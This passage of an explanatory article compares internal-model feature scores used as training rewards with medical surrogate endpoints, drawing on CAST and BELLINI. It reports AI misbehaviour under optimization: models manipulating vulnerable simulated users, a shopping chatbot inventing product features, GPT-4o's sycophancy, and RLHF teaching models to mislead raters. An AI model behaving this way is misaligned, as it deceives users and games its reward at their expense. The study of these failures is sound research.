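# Internal Model Features as Surrogate Endpoints for Human Approval in Training

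## What a surrogate endpoint is and how a model feature can act as one

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. In medicine, that outcome is usually survival or wellbeing, and the surrogate is something a clinic can measure sooner, such as blood pressure. Similarly, developers of language models want output that people approve of, but they cannot ask people about every output, so they train the model to increase a score that predicts approval. In recent experiments, researchers have computed such scores from the model's own internal activity. Much of what medical statisticians have learned over decades about when to rely on a surrogate also applies to these scores, with one large exception that comes from how training works.

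### Training from human preferences

A language model can be treated as a *policy*, π(y|x), which gives the probability of each possible reply y to a prompt x. Developers first fit the policy to a large body of text, then to examples of good replies. After that, they use comparisons between replies, because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two replies than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

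The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, because political positions change. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The data don't include the reason, which could have been the correct name, the caution or just the fuller sentence.

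A *reward model* learns to predict such choices. It gives each output a number r(x, y), and the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, ties those numbers to choices through their difference:

P(person prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-rewarded reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers fit the reward model by making the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward would change nothing, and a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other replies.

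Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model where the people were. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, a policy that moves too far may exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model:

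maximize: average r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu, Shi and Sun call the reward model a "surrogate objective", which fits because ordinary preference training already replaces human judgment with a prediction of it. A score from internal activations also predicts human judgment, but it needs fewer resources and is more restricted.

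### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. When Meta's LLaMA 7B processes the word "bridge", each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, which differ between a sentence about San Francisco and one about dentistry. A standard reward model already uses activations, by multiplying each number in such a list by a weight and adding up the results. Developers usually retrain the whole network along with these weights.

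A *probe* is a small predictor trained on a network's activations while the network itself stays unchanged. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a linear probe on the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small language model. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which a person chose one of two final replies. On 8,000 pairs held back from training, the probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time. Always choosing the longer reply would have been right 51.8% of the time. An earlier version of the paper reported 95.2% for a more elaborate evaluator. Kirin withdrew that figure after finding that the test always put the preferred reply first and that the evaluator mostly favored whichever reply came first.

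Noise in the human labels limits how accurate any predictor can be, so a little over 60% is better than it sounds. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) reached 57 to 62% on the same dataset, whose annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time. They treat 63% as roughly the ceiling, but it could be higher, because two noisy annotators disagree with each other more often than either one picks the worse answer. Under a simple model of that noise, a perfect predictor could match a single annotator's labels up to about 75% of the time.

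Galatolo and Beloucif then used their probe to train policies. They fitted it to 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and ran preference training on those labels, mostly with methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. The resulting policies did better than policies trained on the 500 labelled pairs alone. This is probably the closest published case of an internal score replacing human approval in training. However, another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, judged the results, and nobody asked people whether they preferred the new policies.

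A probe gives a number without much indication of what drives it. *Sparse autoencoders* are an attempt to break activations into parts that a person can name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The encoder turns an activation list x into a much longer list of feature values, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

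f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Each d_i is the direction in activation space for one feature. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt list and the total size of the feature values, and the second penalty pushes most values to zero. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One of the 34 million responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Other features relate to sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, and anyone building an approval score has good reason to look for them.

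The rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the features may miss some of the model's computation. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also say that they lack a rigorous way to check whether the features match what the model computes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's individual neurons give an equally sparse description without an autoencoder.

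In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) combined model features into a score. They counted how often each feature was active on preferred and rejected replies, then kept the 128 features most associated with preferred replies and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. For each new output, they measured how strongly its activations point along each of those 256 directions, and a small network converted the measurements into one score. Their data concerned truthfulness and safety, so the score predicts those and not approval in general. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a related design that learns from human preference pairs and lets developers trace each reward to a small number of features.

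A *feature score* is a number computed from a model's activations to predict human approval, whether it comes from a probe or from autoencoder features. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used similar scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, but to predict factuality rather than approval. Their labels came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, and the probes cost about 90 times less to run than that grader. They took the activations from a *frozen copy*, which is the starting model held fixed while it processes the text the policy produces. The alternative is to take them from the *live model*, the policy itself, whose activations shift during training.

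### What medicine means by a surrogate endpoint

Medicine has established terms for this. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, defines a *biomarker* as a measured characteristic that indicates a biological process or a response to an exposure or treatment. A biomarker "is not a measure of how an individual feels, functions, or survives", which are clinical outcomes. A trial's *true endpoint* is the clinical outcome that matters for that trial. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement used in place of the true endpoint because researchers expect it to predict benefit or harm. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) notes that regulators in the United States and Europe have approved drugs based on blood pressure, LDL cholesterol, HIV viral load and tumour response.

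The working group grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong scientific rationale but too little trial data. A validated surrogate has strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific clinical benefit, and a correlation between patients' readings and their outcomes is not enough. Validation holds only for a particular population, intervention and purpose, which together are called the *context of use*.

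Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, observes that lowering high blood pressure does not immediately change how a patient feels or functions. But trials had amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a trial of a new hypertension drug needed only to show that the drug lowered blood pressure. Using a surrogate can shorten a trial by years. In one form of early breast cancer, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, estimate that it takes about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die. Surrogates also help when the outcome is rare, because a trial in which few patients die needs a great many patients to detect a difference in deaths. They can also be cheaper or less invasive to measure, and they are less affected by later treatments and by deaths from unrelated causes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints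 in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* reports that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

Speed and cost also make surrogates attractive for training language models. A person needs time to read and compare two replies, and reinforcement learning can need far more judgments than people can supply. A probe adds very little computation to a model run that the developer may be doing anyway.

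### Why a good predictor can mislead about an intervention

Buyse and colleagues distinguish two easily confused relationships between a surrogate and the true endpoint. The *individual-level association* is how well the surrogate predicts the true endpoint for a single patient or model output. The *trial-level association* is how well an intervention's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint, across many trials or training runs. A surrogate can have a strong individual-level association and almost no trial-level association.

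Shared causes are one reason. Suppose some underlying quality X raises both the score M and approval G, each with its own independent noise:

M = X + noise

G = X + other noise

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses this model to describe a case where a decision-maker has overlooked a cause. If X and both noise terms have a variance of 1, then M and G correlate at 0.5, and an output that scores 2 points higher on M receives, on average, 1 point more approval. But if an intervention raises M by 2 points without changing X, approval does not change. The correlation correctly predicts approval for naturally occurring outputs, but it does not predict the effect of the intervention.

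In text, X might be the care that went into a reply. Careful replies tend to be both accurate and well organized. If people mainly value accuracy and the score mainly responds to organization, the score will still predict approval on ordinary outputs. But training that raises the score could produce better-organized replies with the same mistakes.

A treatment can also affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. A cancer drug may shrink tumours but damage the heart. Similarly, a training run may raise the score but also make replies longer, which people may dislike regardless of the score. Buyse and colleagues point out that doctors may respond to poor marker readings by giving those patients more aggressive therapy. That therapy can hide the link between the first treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on survival, even when the marker is a perfect surrogate. In the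 extreme case, called the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a marker associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse. For example, some drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised mortality.

### The correspondence and its main limit

The medical terms map onto training as follows.

| Clinical trial | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Patient | One output, in reply to a prompt |
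| Treatment | Training run |
| Biomarker | Feature score |
| Dose | Optimization pressure: training steps, samples per selection, or distance from the starting model |
| Clinical outcome | Human approval, in some defined form |

The top row is the loosest analogy, because a patient exists before treatment and remains the same person after it, while an output doesn't exist until a policy produces it. The prompts are what stay fixed between an untrained and a trained policy, so we have to compare the two policies' replies to the same prompts. The bottom row also needs some care, because approval, unlike death, depends on whom one asks.

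The main difference lies in the treatment. A drug lowers blood pressure by some mechanism and does other things besides, and nobody redesigns the molecule during the trial to get a lower reading. Training does something very close to that. At each step the algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score. Liu, Shi and Sun give the exact policy that the penalized objective from earlier is aiming at:

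π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. How likely an output becomes depends on how likely it was under the starting model and on its score. Approval does not appear in the formula, so optimization amplifies flaws in the score as much as it amplifies merits. Suppose two replies were equally likely at the start and people like them equally well, but a quirk in the probe makes their scores differ by 1. With τ = 1, the higher-scoring reply becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With τ = 0.1, a much weaker penalty, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Real training only approximates this optimum because it uses a finite number of samples, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

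Optimizing a proxy can collapse its statistical relationship with the goal, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the *Goodhart effect*. They argue that the effect's importance depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. Selecting outputs for high scores also favors outputs whose scores are too high by chance. Strong optimization pressure can also push the policy toward outputs unlike any the researchers used to fit the probe, where the old relationship may not hold. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, makes the similar point that a correlation between surrogate and target doesn't establish whether improving the surrogate will keep improving the target as optimization pressure increases.

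Medicine also selects treatments partly by their effect on a marker. Ellenberg mentions that researchers in many diseases use early endpoints to screen treatments for activity. But screening chooses among compounds that already exist, while training keeps generating new candidates and moves toward the ones that score best. If the feature is read from a frozen copy of the model, training can raise the score only by changing the text, because the network that supplies the activations never changes. If it is read from the live model, training can also change the activations that a given text produces. The nearest medical equivalent would be a drug that interferes with the laboratory test used to measure the marker.

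## Deciding what counts as approval and building the score

Developers need to define approval before they collect judgments, just as a trial protocol fixes the endpoint before the first patient enrols, because two developers who both train for approval may be collecting very different judgments. They have to decide whose approval counts, how much the raters know, when the raters give their verdict, and whether they rate one reply or choose between two.

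### The choices that define approval

Approval usually comes from paid annotators or ordinary users. A developer can train annotators and check their work, but annotators judge replies to other people's prompts and can only guess what the person asking needed. Users know what they wanted, and a thumbs-up button collects their verdicts at almost no cost. But a model can win a user's approval in ways that have little to do with the answer. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Manipulating so few users would barely change average approval, so a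 developer who relies on users should also decide which groups to examine separately.

It also matters how much the judge knows. A judge who doesn't know who the South African president is can't reward an answer for giving the right name, and can only go by its tone, its length and its advice to check a recent source. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that preference scores give too little weight to factuality, and that an output's assertiveness skews how many factual errors annotators perceive. Learning the outcome helps people judge assistants. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took advice from assistants, some helpful and some not. Participants who received feedback on the answers judged the helpful assistants more reliable and less mistaken. Without feedback, helpfulness affected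 only how persuasive and how deceptive people found the assistants. Informed approval is probably the better endpoint for most purposes, but it is slow to collect because someone has to look up the facts. A developer who only wants to predict ratings after launch would need uninformed approval.

People can give their verdict as soon as they have read a reply, or after they have acted on it. Most preference training uses immediate verdicts. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated what can go wrong with them. A chatbot advised shoppers, played by another language model, who could not see the product details. A shopper's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the researchers trained the chatbot on satisfaction ratings given right after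 the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two televisions had one, when neither did. When the shoppers gave their ratings after seeing a simulated outcome of their purchase, training raised both measures. Simulated shoppers may be easier to fool than real ones, although a smaller study with human participants also favored the chatbots trained on delayed feedback. Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and the outcomes depend partly on luck.

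The last choice is between ratings and comparisons. People are usually more consistent when they choose between two replies than when they rate one, which is why Liu and colleagues trained SparseRM on differences between scores. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* adds that rating replies on several scales costs more and leaves more room for annotators to disagree. But a comparison doesn't measure how good either reply is, so one is still marked as better even if both name the wrong president.

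For testing a score, a workable definition is a win rate. Take a prompt from the intended use, one reply from the trained policy and one from the starting model. Show both in random order to a person from a named group, with a stated amount of time and information, and count a tie as half a win:

approval effect = P(person prefers the trained policy's reply) − 1/2

An effect of zero means that training made no difference to approval. The definition compares policies rather than isolated outputs, so it gives the effect of a training run directly. Asking the same people for ratings as well would help identify cases where both replies are bad.

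### Approval as a surrogate for benefit

A feature score stands in for approval. Even carefully defined approval is itself a stand-in for benefit to the user. People use an assistant because they want a correct answer, a better email or a sound decision, and their approval predicts those things imperfectly.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, showed the gap between approval and benefit. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting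 sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch based on the users' response. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

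In medical terms, the A/B test was a trial with approval as its endpoint, and the treatment passed. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which amounts to changing when people judge the model. It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the effect of each.

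Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization increases this kind of behavior. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the ideal optimized policy π* introduced earlier, the change in agreement is:

average A under π* − average A under π_ref = Cov(A, exp(r/τ)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over the starting model's replies, and the covariance is over the same replies. Under weak optimization pressure, this means agreement increases if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones.

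Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply gets 1 point more reward than every correcting reply. With τ = 1, the optimized policy agrees 54% of the time. With τ = 0.5, a weaker penalty, it agrees 76% of the time. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the optimized policy would agree just under 3% of the time with τ = 1, so a model that rarely agrees at the start is fairly well protected. Real rewards vary within each group, so when the penalty is weak, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can dominate even if agreeing replies get less reward on average.

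Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in reward, which optimization amplifies, to the preference data. If raters favor replies that affirm their views, the learned reward will be higher for those replies. In the paper's experiments, reward gaps were common and caused behavior to drift in every configuration. Making a feature score more accurate would not solve this problem, because a perfect predictor of approval would carry all of the raters' bias into training.

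Raters do seem to have such a bias, but it has limits. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no instructions. When a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then used one of the versions to discuss policy questions or improve emails. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any other, but they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the one without instructions. Another language model graded the finished emails as about equally good in every group. The researchers changed the model's instructions and not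 its training, so the study measures what raters reward. Training on those ratings might have other effects.

It is less settled whether training on approval also makes wrong answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. They approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the training than before it, although correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct rose from 41% to 65% on the story questions, when training used a reward model built for that task, and by about 18 points on programs.

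However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious bugs in the experiment. For the story questions, the reward model never received the story, and the policy received a version cut so short that the answer could not be determined in 86 to 88% of cases. A policy that can't determine the answer can still learn to sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rising while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still did not rise while accuracy fell, so the missing text may not explain the whole original result.

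They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They question how large the effect is in ordinary training on annotators' judgments, which they distinguish from training on users' feedback. The numbers from Wen and colleagues are probably best read as showing what can happen when the reward is computed without access to the facts. A feature score can easily have the same problem, for example if the developer computes the activations without the document that the answer is about.

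### Building a score: SparseRM

Once a developer has a definition of approval and labels that fit it, building the score takes only a few steps. SparseRM is a useful example because it needs few labels, and the same procedure would work with approval labels.

The data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Liu and colleagues used about 1,000 labelled training examples from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA covers questions that invite common misconceptions, PKU-SafeRLHF covers general safety, and a red-teaming set contains prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. They ran a language model on each prompt and reply together and kept one layer's activations, z, at the last token. For Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, they chose layer 31, which worked best of the three layers with publicly available sparse autoencoders.

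For each autoencoder feature j, with value f_j(z), Liu and colleagues compared how often it was active on the two kinds of reply:

μ_w(j) = share of preferred replies with f_j(z) > 0

μ_l(j) = share of rejected replies with f_j(z) > 0

separation(j) = μ_w(j) − μ_l(j)

A feature that is active on 40% of preferred replies and 10% of rejected ones has a separation of 0.30. Liu and colleagues ranked the features by separation and kept the 128 highest and the 128 lowest. Accuracy fell when they kept fewer and improved little or not at all when they kept more.

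The formula counts whether a feature is active, not how strongly. It also can't be used to distinguish the reasons people prefer a reply from other features that often appear in preferred replies. If accurate replies often advise the reader to check a recent source, as the Ramaphosa reply did, a feature for that advice will rank high even if nobody wanted the advice.

The score uses the selected features' directions and not their values, because so few features are active on any one reply that the values alone leave out much of the information. For each selected feature, that means measuring how far z points along d_j, its decoder direction:

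p_j = z · d_j

The small network that turns these 256 numbers into a score s, called the reward head, has a hidden layer of 512 units. Training leaves the language model and the autoencoder alone and adjusts only the head, to minimize a *margin loss*:

loss = max(0, γ − (s_w − s_l))

Here s_w and s_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, and γ is the lead that the preferred reply should have. With γ = 1, the loss is 0 if the preferred reply leads by 1.5, 0.8 if it leads by 0.2, and 1.5 if it trails by 0.5. Training with margin loss was slightly more accurate than training with the Bradley–Terry loss that reward models normally use, and 7 to 9 points more accurate than treating each reply as good or bad. Unlike under the Bradley–Terry model, though, the gap between two scores doesn't correspond to a definite probability of preference, so a developer would have to calibrate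 the score before using it directly as a reward.

The finished score identified the preferred reply 94.4% of the time on SafeRLHF, 90.2% on the red-teaming set and 93.6% on TruthfulQA. Probes reach only about 60% on Anthropic's conversation data, presumably because two replies that a person merely ranked differ less clearly than a safe reply and a dangerous one.

Much of that accuracy does not depend on which features are selected. When Liu and colleagues replaced the 256 chosen directions with random ones, accuracy was still 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. A head trained on the full activations did as well as SparseRM or slightly better. The information seems to be spread widely through the activations, so a list of the chosen features explains only part of what affects the score. The top features on TruthfulQA include ones labeled "Negation or disagreement" and "Concluding or summarizing statements".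 Liu and colleagues read these as signs that the model judges correctness, but they could also reflect the style of the dataset, in which a correct answer often has to deny a popular belief.

Liu and colleagues then used the score as a filter. They asked the policy to write one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, and computed both scores from the base model's activations. If the supposedly incorrect answer scored higher, they discarded the pair. They trained the policy on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and repeated the cycle five times. Because the score only removed pairs, and nothing rewarded the policy for pushing it ever higher, the optimization pressure on the score was much weaker than in reinforcement learning.

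With Gemma-2-9B-it, filtering improved results by 1.5 to 3.2 points over training on unfiltered pairs. For TruthfulQA, the researchers measured how much probability the trained model gave to the correct multiple-choice options. For safety, they checked whether it gave the preferred reply a higher log-probability than the rejected one. Neither test requires the model to write anything, and no person read its replies. A model can rank two existing replies correctly and still write something worse than both, so how this training affects human approval is still unknown.

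### A simpler score with more labels

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* takes a different route. Its score is a weighted sum of the feature values themselves:

r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + …

The researchers cut a Llama-3 model off at its middle layer and attached a fixed autoencoder encoder there. They then trained the remaining layers and the feature weights on 80,000 preference pairs. This is about 80 times as many pairs as SparseRM uses for one dataset, but the resulting score has parts that people can inspect and adjust. When the researchers changed the weight of one safety feature, scores for safe replies to safety prompts rose and other scores hardly changed.

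Inspecting the features can also reveal possible flaws in the score. GPT-4o labeled one positively weighted feature "Ethical considerations" after examining texts that activate it, but those texts include a line inviting the reader to ask any other questions. If that line alone activates the feature, a policy trained on this score could gain reward by adding it to every reply. The main experiments train no policy, so they don't test this. Such a flaw would be harder to spot in SparseRM, because its reward head combines its inputs in a more complicated way.

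### Frozen copy or live model

Both designs compute their activations in a network separate from the policy in training, so their scores depend only on the text. With a live model, a developer can separate the effect of new text from the effect of changed activations. Write s_0 for the score that a frozen copy gives a reply, and s_θ for the score from the live model with its current weights θ. If a developer fits the score on the starting model and then uses the live model during training, the change in the average score has two parts:

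text change = average s_0 on new replies − average s_0 on old replies

reader change = average s_θ on new replies − average s_0 on new replies

Suppose the average score rises from 1.0 to 2.5 during training, but the new replies average only 1.4 when scored with the frozen copy. Then changes in the text account for 0.4 of the rise, and changes inside the network account for the remaining 1.1.

This matters especially for approval because people judge the text and never see the activations. A change to the reader can therefore raise the score but not approval.

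Some evidence suggests that tuning changes how a model represents a given text. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) ran a base model and its tuned version over the same 80 pairs of replies. Moving the tuned model's activations into the base model, one layer at a time, made the base model favor the preferred replies more, with most of the effect in the middle layers. The study tested only one pair of small models. But Liu and colleagues successfully used autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to read its instruction-tuned version, so features don't necessarily lose their meaning when a model changes.

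Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the score as a fixed number attached to each reply, so the activations change only as a side effect of changing the text. If the developer instead differentiates through the score, each update also pushes the activations directly toward values that raise the score.

A live model has advantages over a frozen copy. It may hold information that never reaches the text, such as whether it invented a quotation. It also changes along with the policy, while a frozen copy has to process text that looks less and less like the examples used to fit the score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model based on this idea, which combines its own representation of a reply with the policy's current last-layer activations and gives those activations more weight as training proceeds. Training with this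 reward model did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on automated comparisons.

After each policy update, Huang and colleagues also retrain the reward head without new human labels. They treat the highest-scoring replies in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring ones as rejected. This can help the head adapt to new activations, but it adds no information about what people like. If the head ranks a group of replies wrongly, retraining reinforces that ranking, and an extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores.

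Researchers can also use the policy's own activations for diagnosis without including them in the reward. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained probes on models after preference training to estimate what feedback each model had absorbed and compare it with the feedback it had received.

Using a frozen copy usually adds little computation. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model already requires running that model over every reply, and the same run produces the frozen activations. Even developers who train on the live model's score can record the frozen score too, and see during training how much of any improvement comes from the text.

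## How treatments improved a biomarker and harmed patients

Even when a feature score rises entirely because of new text, human approval may stay the same or fall. This problem is well documented in medicine because researchers eventually ran trials large enough to count deaths or broken bones among people whose markers had improved.

These are the worst cases. More often, a surrogate just makes a treatment look better than it is. Ciani and colleagues report that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate benefits by more than 40% compared with trials of outcomes that matter to patients. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 104%.

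In the simplest case, a treatment's effect through the marker and its effects by other routes add up:

effect on outcome = a · b + d

Here a is how much the treatment changes the marker, b is how much each unit of that change affects the outcome, and d is the treatment's effect on the outcome through other routes. Early trials measure a, and studies of untreated patients measure the correlation between marker and outcome, but neither measures d. The correlation is also an unreliable estimate of b, because it can be strong even when b is zero.

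The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints a diagram from 1996 in which the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets set out four ways a surrogate can fail:

- The marker is not on the causal path to the disease, so b is zero.
- The disease has several causal paths, and the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the marker.
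- The treatment works by a path that the marker doesn't reflect, so a trial of the marker misses a real benefit. For example, interferon gamma reduced serious infections in patients with an inherited immune disorder without measurably improving their white cells' ability to kill bacteria.
- The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease process, which show up in d.

The treatment can also change what the marker means. The diagram leaves out this failure, which matters a great deal for training. Most real cases combine more than one of these failures.

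### Harm by another route: CAST and BELLINI

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients entered the first phase, all with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors tried up to three drugs on each patient (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) and used a portable heart monitor to check whether any of them suppressed the extra beats. They found an effective drug for 1,727 patients, and only those patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to an effective drug or a placebo. The marker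 had therefore already improved in everyone who took a drug in the main trial.

Over an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs more than tripled the combined rate of cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, the events they were supposed to prevent. After a year, 90% of the treated patients and 95% of the placebo patients were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The investigators stopped both drugs and continued with moricizine, which had not increased deaths. They later stopped moricizine too, after 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

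Nobody has established exactly why the patients died. In a later count, 43 patients on encainide or flecainide had died from arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo, and 17 had died from other heart problems, compared with 5. Most of the deaths from other heart problems followed a new heart attack. New nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so the drugs may have left the heart less able to survive an attack. Both drugs slow electrical signals through heart muscle, which can set off dangerous rhythms in damaged tissue.

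In the equation, the drugs' total effect was 4.7 extra deaths per 100 patients. If suppressing the extra beats prevented one death per 100, the drugs' other effects caused 5.7, or 4.7 if it prevented none. The trial measured only the total, so the extra beats could have been a minor cause of death or just a sign of a damaged heart.

Hedging in a language model could be like the extra heartbeats. Suppose a model hedges when it can't answer a question reliably, so people tend to reject replies full of hedges. Training against a hedging feature would remove the hedges, but it could also teach the model to state guesses as facts.

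The mechanism is clearer in BELLINI, a trial of venetoclax, a cancer drug that blocks a protein keeping some cancer cells alive. Kumar, Harrison and colleagues (2020) reported the trial in *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone in patients with relapsed or refractory multiple myeloma (BELLINI)*. It enrolled 291 people whose myeloma, a blood cancer, had returned or stopped responding to treatment. All received two standard drugs, 194 also received venetoclax, and the other 97 received a placebo.

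The main measure was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Venetoclax nearly doubled the median, from 11.5 to 22.4 months, and the share of patients who responded to treatment rose from 68% to 82%. But when the US Food and Drug Administration issued a warning about the trial in 2019, 41 venetoclax patients (21%) had died, compared with 11 placebo patients (11%).

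Progression-free survival improved even though it counts deaths, because it records only whichever comes first, progression or death. Many more patients had their cancer progress than died, and the delay in progression outweighed the extra deaths. Infections explain at least part of the harm. Eight patients in the venetoclax group died of infections during treatment, compared with none in the placebo group.

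The excess of deaths looked smaller in the final analysis. After nearly four years, the risk of death was about 1.2 times as high with venetoclax, a difference that chance could explain. Patients whose cancer cells carried a particular genetic rearrangement seemed to benefit from the drug without the extra deaths, although there were few such patients. Progression-free survival may therefore be a reasonable surrogate in some patients but a dangerous one in others.

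A training run could have the same pattern if it made most replies slightly better and a few much worse. The average feature score would rise, especially if the probe had not been trained on the kind of reply that was getting worse, such as confident but dangerous medical advice.

### A marker off the causal path: torcetrapib

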